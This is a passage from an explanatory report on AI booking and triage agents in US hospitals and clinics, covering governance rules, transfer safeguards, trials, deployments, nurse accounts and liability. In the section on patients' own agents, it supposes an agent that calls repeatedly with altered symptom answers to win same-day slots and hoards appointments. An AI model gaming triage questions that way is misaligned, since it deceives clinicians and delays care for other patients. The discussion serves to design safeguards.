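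CHAI released a series of governance playbooks on May 27, 2026. According to CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), the playbooks directly informed a new certification that the Joint Commission launched soon afterwards. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes the certification as voluntary. The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. A New Jersey health system was the first to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*).

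The Joint Commission certifies the organization, not the AI products it uses. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the program also doesn't evaluate whether a use case is appropriate. A certified hospital has shown that it has people and procedures for deciding what its agents may do, but not that a particular decision, such as letting an agent book callers with chest tightness, was right.

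The playbooks apply more directly to the agent. CHAI lists eight topics for them, including risk assessments and the management of outside suppliers. For a phone agent, the risk assessment could cover what happens when a caller mentions a symptom halfway through a booking. The supplier contract could require the vendor to announce any change to the model before it takes effect. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) wants health systems to define who is accountable for an AI tool's risks over its entire life. Without someone accountable, a limit that worked at launch can fail months later because a department changed its hours or staff and nobody updated the agent.

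### Where health systems draw the line

Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), a repost of a Becker's Hospital Review article, quotes executives from five health systems describing their own rules. Lee Schwamm, the chief digital health officer of Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, said the organization requires human review for all clinical decision and diagnostic support tools. People first validate operational and administrative tools extensively. Tools that exceed set benchmarks may then act on their own, with periodic audits.

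UCHealth in Colorado uses agents in scheduling. Its chief medical and innovation officer, Richard Zane, said that AI may strongly recommend an order and prepare it, but a clinician has to click "accept". He said this limit is set by regulation, liability and culture, "not by what the models can already do".

Hoag, a two-hospital system in California, had not deployed any agents when the article appeared in April. Kathy Azeez-Narain, its chief digital officer, said that a physician is responsible for the outcome of anything that influences a care decision.

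Yale New Haven's rule depends on what a tool is for and Hoag's on what it affects, so they could give opposite results for the man with the tight chest. A hospital with a rule like Yale New Haven's would probably class a booking agent as administrative. Once the agent had passed its benchmarks, nobody would review his twelve-day wait unless the next audit happened to include it. Under Hoag's rule, a physician would have to answer for the appointment date because it influences his care. Applied strictly, Hoag's rule would also cover many harmless bookings, so a hospital would need a quick way to separate them from his.

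Other hospital systems limit the agent's purpose. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes ANNA, an agent at WellSpan Health in Pennsylvania that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. ANNA only monitors patients' safety and contacts them about gaps in their care, such as an overdue check. A person reviews every interaction before WellSpan gives the agent more autonomy. If each review took one minute, 140,000 calls would take about 2,300 hours a month, or the work of roughly 15 full-time staff, so WellSpan presumably intends this level of review to be temporary. CommonSpirit, a large hospital chain, keeps a clinician between the patient and any AI tool that makes a diagnosis. That rule wouldn't cover a booking agent, even though a booking agent can delay a patient's care.

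### Turning the policy into software settings

A clinic that wants its agent to book only routine visits can start with visit types, the categories in its appointment system, such as "annual physical", "vaccination" or "new problem". Each type has a set length and a set of clinicians. The clinic lists the types the agent may book, and staff handle every other request. This allows finer control than the AWS settings that switch all scheduling on or off. The clinic can permit annual physicals and any follow-up that a clinician has ordered but withhold "new problem" visits, because nobody has assessed the problem yet.

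The man with the tight chest asks for a routine appointment, so the agent could choose "annual physical" and stay within its permissions. Because the list alone doesn't protect him, the agent has to ask why he wants to come in before it offers him a slot.

Each department needs its own booking questions. An orthopedic clinic might ask which joint hurts and whether the patient has fallen, while a cardiology clinic might ask whether the symptoms are new. Each answer leads to another question, a visit type with a latest acceptable date, or a staff member. If the department's clinicians approve every branch, the questions work as a small protocol. The language model can phrase the questions, but ordinary code should choose the next one, so the agent can't skip a branch when the caller changes the subject. In a California health plan, unlicensed staff may not use a caller's answers to decide when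 the caller needs to be seen, so the safest branch for any symptom leads to a licensed person.

Fixed transfer rules, which predate AI, run alongside the questions and interrupt them. Cleveland Clinic describes one that human phone operators use at a family health center in Ohio. Operators compare the caller's symptoms with a list of key words, and they transfer complaints such as chest pain, shortness of breath, loss of vision or severe abdominal pain straight to a primary care hotline. Nurses call back patients with less urgent symptoms on a schedule, one every 20 minutes. The team had found that some patients waiting for callbacks needed attention sooner.

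An agent can apply the same kind of list. Kayser reports that AWS's approach includes rules for situations that require a person, and that these rules are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. Such a rule should keep running after the booking is complete, since a caller may not mention a chest symptom until the end of the call.

The rule also works only if someone is available to take the call. At Rush, a Chicago health system, an AI agent relied on clinic hours that were two or three days out of date. The American Medical Association reports that the error looked like a hallucination, something the model had made up, but came from bad data and a bad process for handling it. Rush kept using the technology while it fixed both. An agent with similarly outdated hours could transfer the man to a nurse line that had already closed. To reduce this risk, the clinic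 can have the agent read him an approved emergency instruction before it tries the transfer, and send the call to a second number if nobody answers.

The clinic must also decide what the agent may write to the medical record. UCHealth's agents, for example, have no access to ordering. A booking agent might be allowed to create, move and cancel appointments for the caller it has identified, and to add a short note about the call. It doesn't need permission to change the caller's medication list or another patient's visit. The note should keep the caller's own words. If he says his chest is "a bit tight across the front" and the agent writes "routine visit, no concerns", a nurse reading the schedule has no reason to phone him.

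UCHealth also keeps full audit logs. To reconstruct a call, a clinic needs the caller's words, the questions the agent asked, the rule that did or didn't trigger a transfer, the slots it offered, and the versions of the model and rules in use. A log of completed bookings alone would show the man's call as a success. UCHealth's other controls include live performance dashboards and a kill switch that stops the agents immediately. A clinic that has cut its phone staff may be slow to use a kill switch, because it is useful only if people can take over the calls.

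### How much a trial period can show

Zane said UCHealth's agents can start in a "shadow-like mode" and earn autonomy once they prove accurate. As in the shadow deployment that FDA describes, the agent's choices don't take effect during the trial. For a booking agent, the clinic would compare the visit type, doctor and latest date the agent chose with those staff chose, and check whether the agent and staff chose to transfer the same callers.

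A trial can measure booking errors fairly quickly because every call includes a booking, but missed symptoms take much longer to measure. Callers mentioned a symptom in 2.74% of Polaris's scheduling calls. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 calls would include about 274 such callers. If one in ten of them had an emergency (an assumed figure), there would be about 27 emergencies. Even if the agent transferred all 27, its true miss rate could be as high as about 11%, by the rule of thumb used for Utah's prescription pilots.

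A clinic could get a better estimate by playing recordings of past emergency calls to the agent, or by having staff phone it and act out symptoms. Both methods test the agent on many emergencies in a short time, but they don't show how often real callers will describe a symptom in a way that nobody thought to test.

An agent that agrees with staff on 99% of bookings during a trial could still disagree with them on more than a third of the calls in which the caller has a symptom, because those calls are so few. A hospital that gives agents autonomy once they pass a threshold, as Yale New Haven does for administrative tools, would need a separate threshold for calls with symptoms.

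### Duke's voice agent and other cancer lines

Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent works on a nurse triage line, so its results are directly relevant to clinical limits. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026), a short secondary account by a doctor, gives the figures behind the drop that Hughes reported. Before the pilot, 75% of calls went directly to triage nurses, compared with 26% with the agent. Yesil also gives a projected saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs.

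Ellipsis Health built the agent, which is called Sage. According to Yesil, it collects intake information and filters out requests that aren't clinical. The agent therefore decides whether a call is clinical, and a patient whose call it misclassifies may not reach a nurse in time. Ellipsis Health has announced that Sage can now also assess symptoms in real time with technology from another company, Clearstep. It is unclear whether Duke uses that function.

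Filtering is harder with cancer patients because, as Yesil points out, a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in someone undergoing chemotherapy. A patient might mention it in passing while asking to move Thursday's infusion. The fall from 75% to 26% would look the same whether the agent had filtered out only questions about parking and appointment times or some of these patients' calls as well. If 1% (again an assumed figure) of the 490 calls that no longer reached a nurse should have reached one, about five patients in every 1,000 calls would wait longer than they should. Yesil similarly warns that fewer calls don't show that decisions are safer.

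Reimagine Care answers symptom calls and messages for cancer practices. John Elliott, its US head of growth, said in a presentation that the AI recognizes what a patient wants and finds the right person to deal with it, while the company's own oncology-trained nurses make the clinical decisions (Caffrey, 2026, *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits*).

Elliott's examples show why a fixed list of symptoms isn't enough for these patients. A mild cough may need no alert in a patient taking paclitaxel, a common chemotherapy drug, but it does in a patient taking trastuzumab deruxtecan, which can inflame and scar the lungs. In another example, a woman with advanced lung cancer developed a fever nine days into her second round of treatment, around when her white blood cells were expected to be at their lowest. The service immediately escalated her case as a possible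 infection, and her clinic saw her that evening. An agent without the date of her last treatment could easily have rated her as less urgent.

The company says patients reach a live clinician in nine minutes on average and its nurses send 3% of cases back to the patient's own practice. It also cites an actuarial analysis of Medicare patients that found 77% fewer emergency department visits. These figures cover the whole service, including its nurses, so they don't measure how well the AI sorts calls. Fewer emergency visits are good only if the patients who stayed away didn't need to go.

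Barry Russo, who runs a cancer practice in Fort Worth, Texas, said his practice had struggled to keep a consistent triage team and handed the work to Reimagine Care more than three years ago. He was pleased with the result. At the same meeting, a pharmacy director from the Mayo Clinic asked how the company handles practices that want different protocols. Any shared service faces this difficulty, because one practice may not have authorized a disposition that another has approved.

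### Amazon's agents at UC San Diego and Temple

AWS has reported larger numbers for Amazon Connect Health, but for simpler work. A spokesperson told Kayser that the product had cut about one minute from calls averaging four minutes at UC San Diego Health. Staff there spent roughly 630 fewer hours a week verifying patients' identities, which at one minute per call implies nearly 38,000 calls a week. The share of callers who hung up before anyone helped them fell by 30% overall and by 60% in some departments.

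Fewer abandoned calls could improve safety. A man with chest tightness who hangs up after ten minutes on hold gets no triage, and an agent that answers at once gives him a chance to mention the symptom. But AWS didn't report how many of the callers who stayed on the line had urgent symptoms, or what happened to them. The hours saved came from identity checks, so the figures provide little evidence about whether the agent respects a clinical limit.

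Temple Health in Philadelphia began using its agent in June, also for identity checks, and the agent now handles thousands of those calls each week. Temple plans to add prescription management, portal password resets and general information. Naji Shafi, who directs healthcare AI at AWS, said the company advises health systems to start with a narrow use, show that the agent works there and then expand. This is sensible, but success at one task doesn't always carry over to the next. An agent can verify identities perfectly and still miss the danger in a refill request from a patient who has started using a rescue inhaler every two hours.

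### Sorting messages before a nurse reads them

According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, Duke's endocrinology clinic receives hundreds of written messages from patients each week, and nurses used to open every one to decide where it should go. A language model now labels each message with a category that nurses can see before they open it. Nurses still route the messages, but they can sort them by label, handle similar requests together and look for urgent ones first.

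The team, which built and uses the tool, estimates from a before-and-after comparison that average turnaround fell from about three days to one. It began a formal evaluation in February 2026. It is also working on automatic routing for messages that need little clinical judgment, such as scheduling requests and forms.

The labels already affect how long some patients wait, even though a nurse reads everything. A patient with diabetes might write, "Can I move my appointment? I've been vomiting since last night." If the model labels this as scheduling, the message may wait in a batch that nurses read later. With automatic routing, it would go to a scheduler and might never reach a nurse. The clinic could guard against this by using a fixed rule to check for symptoms in every message the model labels as administrative.

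### Who measured the results

| Deployment | Source of the figures | Comparison | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent | Duke's pilot, through press accounts | Share of calls going directly to nurses, before and after | None reported |
| Reimagine Care | The company | An actuarial analysis for emergency visits, none given for response times | None reported |
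| Amazon Connect Health at UC San Diego Health | AWS, the vendor | Call times and abandoned calls, before and after | None reported |
| Amazon Connect Health at Temple Health | A Temple manager, through AWS | None | None reported |
| Duke endocrinology message labels | The project team | Average turnaround, before and after | None reported |

A deployment that reports no missed emergencies may still have had some. To count them, a health system could match its call logs against emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths over the next few days. Nurses would then listen to the matching calls in which the agent had booked the caller or turned them away without a transfer. The count would be too low because some patients will have gone to another hospital. A cancer center could do this better than most because its patients come back often. It could also send a random share of calls to human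 staff during the rollout to see whether the agent misses more emergencies than people do.

### How Duke chooses a cancer patient's doctor and date

Booking can involve as much clinical judgment as triage. When a newly diagnosed cancer patient phones Duke, a coordinator reads the patient's chart and applies scheduling rules that determine which doctor the patient should see and how soon. This takes 10 to 15 minutes.

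The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built the Oncology Access Assistant to read patient charts for scheduling coordinators. When a coordinator enters a patient's record number, the software retrieves 18 months of notes, scan reports, lab and pathology results and diagnosis codes, along with notes from other health systems. It gives these records and the scheduling rules to a language model. About 14 seconds later, the model returns two answers, "schedule with" and "schedule within", and cites the parts of the chart that support them. The coordinator reviews the result before booking. Duke started with breast cancer patients on March 3, 2026, and planned to add gastrointestinal cancers in the summer.

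"Schedule within" is effectively a triage disposition, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report* (2026) counts the tool's cases as "new patient triages". The tool's authority comes from the scheduling rules, much as a protocol's would. A scheduling coordinator checks each answer, so the review isn't necessarily sign-off by a clinician. The coordinator can confirm that the model applied the rules to the right scan, but someone without clinical training will find it harder to notice when the rules don't suit a particular patient.

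In testing, the tool matched the answers of the project's clinical leads in 29 of 30 past cases. The one failure involved ambiguous wording about how recent a scan was, which a person might also have misread. With only 30 cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 17%, or between zero and about 13 errors among the 77 patients the tool handled in its first three weeks. The results don't include how coordinators would have done on the same charts, and they don't separate dates that were too late from dates that were too early, although only late dates are dangerous for a patient with an aggressive tumor.

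The team estimates that the tool saved 15.74 hours over those 77 patients. This estimate subtracts 14 seconds of computing from 12.5 minutes of manual reading per patient, so it seems to omit the time the coordinator spends on review. If a careful review takes four minutes per patient, the saving falls by about five hours. A hospital that had counted on the full saving might be tempted to shorten the reviews.

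### Overbooking patients who may not come

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some book two patients into one slot. Software can use past attendance and other data to estimate each patient's chance of missing a visit, and then choose whom to double-book, without anyone making what looks like a clinical decision.

Double-booking causes the least waiting when it pairs the patients most likely to miss their appointments. If two patients each have a 40% chance of not coming, both turn up only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If each has a 10% chance, both turn up 81% of the time, and the clinic runs late. The software therefore puts the first pair in the same slot. For each patient who comes, there is still a 60% chance that the other comes too and one of them has to wait. A patient with a good attendance record gets a slot alone.

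Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied the effect at a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher predicted chance of missing visits. They showed that the best standard scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Those methods minimize a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime, and this sum can be low even if one group does most of the waiting.

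Samorani and colleagues then changed the goal to minimizing the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest. This removed the disparity at a similar overall cost to the clinic. Methods that didn't use race failed to achieve both. The effective fix therefore requires the software to take race into account, which some patients and lawyers will oppose. The study measured time in the waiting room, not effects on health.

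Overbooking can also directly harm care. A patient who has missed three visits for poorly controlled diabetes may need a full appointment more than anyone else that day, but the attendance model predicts only that she is unlikely to come. If her slot is double-booked and she does come, she may get half the usual time or leave because the wait is too long. Either could make her more likely to miss the next visit, which would raise her predicted no-show risk again.

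A clinic can also use a no-show prediction to help the patient attend, such as by having the agent offer a reminder call, transport or a video visit. The agent's scope limit could let it make those offers freely but double-book only visit types that clinicians have approved for this. Clinicians should have a say in the scheduling weights, since a high penalty for the doctor's idle time produces more double-booking. Callers can't tell whether someone else has been given the same slot.

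### Patients' own booking agents

Patients and their families are also starting to use AI to deal with clinics. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) reports that caregivers increasingly use general-purpose chatbots to manage referrals, scheduling and forms. An agent could also book the visit itself. In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, says these agents are coming and that health systems must either block them or build their own.

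Most of a clinic's safeguards are designed for conversations with the patient. Suppose the man with the tight chest tells his own agent to get him the next routine appointment and doesn't mention his symptom. When his agent asks the clinic's agent for a slot, the request contains no words that would trigger the clinic's transfer rule. If the clinic's agent asks about new symptoms, his agent may say there are none, because it has no record of any. He could then wait twelve days even though both agents followed their instructions exactly.

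An agent that tries hard to get an early date could call repeatedly with slightly different answers until it learned which symptoms produce a same-day visit. It could also hold several slots and cancel all but one at the last minute, or check for cancellations every few minutes. In the US metropolitan areas that Kayser cites, patients already wait an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical. An agent that takes every cancelled slot would make patients without an agent wait even longer.

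Blocking these agents would prevent some of this, but a clinic may not be able to recognize one on the phone. A ban could also shut out people who need help with calls, such as a deaf patient or a daughter who manages her mother's appointments. A hospital-run agent keeps the clinic's own questions in place, though patients may prefer an assistant that works with every clinic they use.

A clinic could instead let outside agents do a limited set of tasks, such as looking up open slots and moving visits whose timing a clinician has already set. For a new visit, the clinic could hold the slot for an hour and send the patient a short list of symptom questions to answer personally, by text or phone. The man's agent could still choose the day of his visit, but he would have to answer the question about his chest himself.

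## What staff accounts, incidents and legal disputes show

Nurses who work with hospital software can describe failures that a dashboard doesn't record, such as a wrong score that nobody could change. Investigators and courts can reconstruct a single failure in more detail. Few of these accounts involve an agent that books or triages patients, and many come from people with a stake in the argument.

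### AI Now's study of nurses

In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study of hospital nursing. *AI Comes for Nursing* opens with Susan, a fictional nurse who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift. Wells and Park based her night on the experiences of real nurses, so no single nurse necessarily lived through all of it.

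According to a Chinese news summary, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United (NNU), the largest US nurses' union. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or how types of hospital differ.

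Wells and Park started the study's inventory of AI tools with those that nurses named in the focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and revised the list after the workshop. They left out older scoring systems in which experts had set the points in advance. That rule would include a language model that interviews callers but exclude a fixed telephone protocol, though both can produce a disposition. Susan's night includes a staff rostering system, alerts from a remote nurse, AI-written chart summaries and orders, and an on-screen "AI nurse" that helps discharge patients.

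Wells and Park examine three products in depth: Timpani, which assigns nurses to shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and the charting tools from Epic, a maker of medical record systems. None of the three is a scheduling or triage agent. Timpani schedules only staff, and doesn't book patients or decide how long they wait.

Nurses told Wells and Park that Timpani had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA Healthcare, the hospital chain that uses Timpani, replied that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure the software's performance and that the software saves nurse managers a lot of time, 格隆汇 reports. HCA is right about the sample, but saving managers time doesn't show that the intensive care unit had enough nurses.

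### When a nurse disagrees with the software

Susan spends a week looking for someone who can override her roster and finds nobody. HCA says nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarizes a Wired investigation. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, told Wired that she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and received different ones more than half the time.

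Both accounts could be true. In a favorable article in HCA Healthcare's own magazine, a nurse coordinator who builds her unit's rosters with Timpani finds it easy to use. She can change a shift herself, while a bedside nurse may have to find a coordinator and persuade her. A hospital could create the same problem with a triage agent if it promises that "a nurse can override it" but gives override permission to only one nurse, who works days.

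Some software doesn't let nurses correct its output. In a 2024 NNU survey, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgment (Advisory Board, 2024). ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* adds that 29% of nurses at facilities using devices that record patients' images and sounds couldn't change the resulting assessments, such as pain scores.

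Disagreeing with an alert can be hard for staff even when the software allows it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the experience of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. The hospital's system flagged a newly arrived elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to move her to a room immediately. Hart noticed that she was a dialysis patient, for whom the usual large volume of fluid could be dangerous, and objected. The charge nurse wanted to follow the alert, and the treatment changed only after a doctor intervened. The alert may have been reasonable given the data available to the system, but the patient was protected by a nurse who could see her and a doctor who happened to be nearby.

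Telephone triage nurses have described a different pressure, to keep calls short. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former advice nurses said that Kaiser Permanente's managers criticize nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call times affect their monthly scores. One nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man until police reached him, knowing that the call would raise her average for weeks. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance and says that people review the results of its monitoring tools. Sanchez, a union steward, said she hadn't seen anyone fired over call length.

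A clinic that adds a triage agent could unintentionally make this pressure worse. Suppose 60 of every 100 calls are simple and last 5 minutes, and the other 40 last 15. Nurses who handle all the calls average 9 minutes per call. If the agent takes all the simple ones, the nurses' average rises to 15 even though no nurse has slowed down. If the clinic kept its old target for call length, it would then penalize nurses for taking the calls the agent is supposed to escalate.

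In July 2026 California lawmakers were considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated care recommendations, The Markup reported. Nursing unions had been asking for such protection since at least early 2025, according to OR Manager (2025).

### Surveys of nurses, doctors and patients

NNU's 2024 survey covered more than 2,300 registered nurses and union members. The headline result was that 60% didn't trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI, which measures trust in employers, not in the software. Some of the other percentages describe small groups. For example, 12% of respondents had seen nurses' spoken handoffs replaced by computer-generated reports, and 48% of those using the reports said they didn't match their own assessments. If the nurses using the reports were the same 12%, about 130 people reported a mismatch.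 The union was also campaigning on the issue at the time.

Surveys by companies that sell to hospitals report more positive views. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical information and software, found that 45% of nurses thought generative AI could reduce burnout by "automating documentation, triaging routine patient questions, and streamlining workflows". A nurse who wanted help only with paperwork could have agreed, so the figure doesn't measure support for automated triage. But Knowledgespeak reports that in the company's research, 53% of nurses worried about weaker decision-making skills or too much reliance on algorithms, and only 22% said their institutions had published policies on generative AI.

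In *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that nearly 65% of the more than 500 US nurses it surveyed were using more AI tools than a year earlier, and that nurses strongly believed in the technology's potential. This is consistent with the union's survey, because a nurse can think a tool is promising and still expect her hospital to use it to cut staff.

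Doctors and patients have answered equally general questions. In the American Medical Association's November 2024 survey of 1,183 physicians, 47% ranked more oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments.

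Neither question describes a phone call to a clinic. A caller who prefers a nurse to an agent might change his mind if the nurse couldn't call back for three hours. A useful survey would describe a symptom, offer a choice between an agent now and a nurse later, and vary the wait.

### What unions and professional bodies want

National Nurses United (NNU) called for a pause on AI in healthcare in 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*). It has since organized many protests, including one planned for August 27, 2026, to demand that hospitals cut ties with Palantir, the data company that developed Timpani with HCA. The union's *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir* (2026) gives its reasons, which extend well beyond nursing. The union doesn't rule out that AI could help its members, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union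 Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*.

The New York State Nurses Association alleges that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of an AI system, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Unions have jobs to protect, which gives them a reason to emphasize the software's failures, while hospitals have a reason to emphasize its savings. Job cuts can also affect the safety of a triage line, because an agent can escalate a call only if the clinic still employs nurses to take it.

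The American Nurses Association (ANA) accepts more use of AI. It held a meeting of experts on April 22, 2026, and published a consensus report two weeks later. According to HIT Consultant (2026), ANA wants AI to support nursing judgment without replacing it, names automation bias as a main risk, and holds that nurses "remain the final accountable decision-makers". That principle is hard to apply to the nurses in NNU's survey who couldn't change a score, because it would be unfair to hold them accountable for a decision that the software didn't let them make.

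ANA also wants AI training to become a core requirement for registered nurses. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of ANA's parent organization, the American Nurses Enterprise, told Hagland (2026) that he wants bedside nurses to help choose the tools (*Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). Experienced nurses on a triage line would know which phrases callers use for chest pain and which transfers go unanswered at lunchtime.

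### Incidents on record

The best-documented failures come from older kinds of software that lost track of patients. In July 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported on a new medical record system at a hospital in Spokane, Washington. When a clinician's order didn't match a valid destination, the system sent it to a queue that staff didn't know about. More than 11,000 orders for appointments, tests and other care went missing this way, and the department's reviewers identified 149 patients who had suffered harm. One was a homeless veteran at risk of suicide. Nobody booked his psychiatric follow-up, and he later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself.

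In March 2024, the inspector general described a related failure in Columbus, Ohio. After a patient missed a mental health appointment, an error in the same record system left schedulers without a prompt to make the required attempts to rebook it. The patient died of an accidental overdose some weeks later. The inspector general also found inadequate care by staff, so the software was only one of the causes.

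Neither case involved AI, but a booking agent could fail in the same way. In Spokane, the clinicians placed their orders and reasonably assumed that someone would act on them. If an agent tells the man with the tight chest that a nurse will call him back, then sends the request to an unmonitored inbox, he will probably wait for the call instead of seeking help.

Telephone triage leaves a record, so after William Mead's death and the failure of the Covid script in England, investigators could examine the questions and recordings and find what was missing.

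Lawsuits and regulators' actions have mostly concerned uses of healthcare software other than scheduling and triage. In a case filed in 2023, families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth let an algorithm, nH Predict, cut short older patients' rehabilitation against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides planning and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The case is relevant to authorization limits because it concerns whether software went beyond its stated role, and the plaintiffs need the company's internal records to prove that it did.

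In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. The state alleged that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely its product made things up. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose more about the product's accuracy. The state used consumer protection law, which applies whether or not a product is a medical device. The same law could also apply to a vendor that exaggerated how reliably its booking agent transfers emergencies.

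ECRI, an independent patient safety organization, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* explains that its reviewers choose topics using incident investigations, reporting databases and their own tests. In one test, a chatbot wrongly approved an electrode placement that could have burned a patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*.

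This ranking provides little evidence about phone agents. ECRI deliberately tested general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and excluded those designed for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking also reflects experts' judgment of the danger, so chatbots' first place doesn't mean that they caused more injuries than the hazards below them.

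### Why reporting systems may miss an agent's mistakes

MAUDE, FDA's public database of device problems, covers products that legally count as devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions linked to their devices. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These duties don't cover administrative software. If an agent's booking function isn't a device, the vendor doesn't have to report that the agent gave a man with chest tightness an appointment twelve days away. Doctors' offices, many of which buy phone agents, don't have to report problems even when the product is a device.

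Staff may not know that AI was involved in a problem, or where to report it. ECRI's *AI Resources* page offers a guide that covers both. A receptionist who finds an urgent patient in a routine slot may move the appointment without reporting the error, so the vendor never learns of it.

Hospitals' incident systems depend on someone noticing an error. When a nurse misjudges a call, a colleague may overhear it, or the nurse may realize the mistake an hour later and phone back. No colleague is there to overhear an agent working alone, and a patient who asked for a routine appointment and received one may never suspect an error.

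For these reasons, a database with no reports is weak evidence that an agent is safe, and a few reports can't give an error rate. Ten reported failures would be alarming in 10,000 calls and much less so in 10 million, but databases rarely record how many calls there were. The FDA warns that MAUDE can't be used to calculate how often problems occur. Spokane was unusual because the lost orders were all in one queue, so reviewers could count them and check what had happened to the patients.

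A single well-investigated case can justify a change. For example, if an agent once transferred a caller to a closed nurse line, a hospital can check its own nurse line's hours without knowing how often such transfers happen nationally.

### Who may be liable

US courts have not settled who pays when a triage agent exceeds its authority. An injured patient would probably sue for negligence. He would have to prove that someone owed him a duty of care, acted unreasonably and thereby caused the injury. He could also bring a product liability claim against the developer, although states differ on whether software counts as a product.

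A court would look at what the clinician named as supervisor did or should have done, and wouldn't automatically hold that clinician liable for everything the agent does. In 2024 guidance, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, held physicians responsible for the AI tools they use. How this applies is fairly clear for a doctor who reads a recommendation and follows it, but much less clear for a medical director whose name is on a protocol and who never saw the call.

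A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. Software isn't an employee, but the hospital still chooses, configures and monitors it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The decision involved a small sum and doesn't bind US courts, but a hospital would be unwise to try the same argument.

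US makers of drugs and many medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass the warning on. That defense is poorly suited to an agent that speaks directly to the caller, because no doctor is there to relay the warning.

The table applies these principles to the man's call, assuming that the delay injured him.

| What happened | Whose conduct a court would probably examine | Likely defense |
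|---|---|---|
| The agent told him it was a strained muscle, although its settings barred medical advice | The developer's design and the hospital's testing | Each blames the other |
| The hospital used a booking agent to rate his symptom | The hospital's | The vendor approved the setup |
| The agent followed a protocol with no question about pain at rest | The clinicians who approved the protocol, and the hospital's | Other experts would have approved it |
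| A nurse approved the twelve-day wait without reading the transcript | The nurse's and her employer's | The agent's summary left out the symptom |
| The agent transferred him to a closed nurse line | The hospital's | The vendor failed to update the hours |

In the fourth case, a log showing that the nurse approved the disposition in three seconds would hurt her defense. But if the hospital had given her 200 dispositions an hour to review, its conduct would look worse than hers. In experiments, reviewers often miss wrong advice even without such a workload, so a hospital can't easily claim that it couldn't have foreseen the error.

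### Should developers answer for their devices?

Vaidya reported that provider groups asked FDA in October 2026 to make developers responsible for generative AI devices. The American Hospital Association (2025) had made a related request the previous December for risk-based standards for vendors and developers to measure their devices after deployment.

Testing is a strong argument for making the developer responsible. A developer knows when it has changed the model and can run thousands of simulated callers through the new version overnight. A clinic with four doctors can't do that and may not learn of the change. Responsibility would also give the developer a financial reason to fix a fault for every customer at once.

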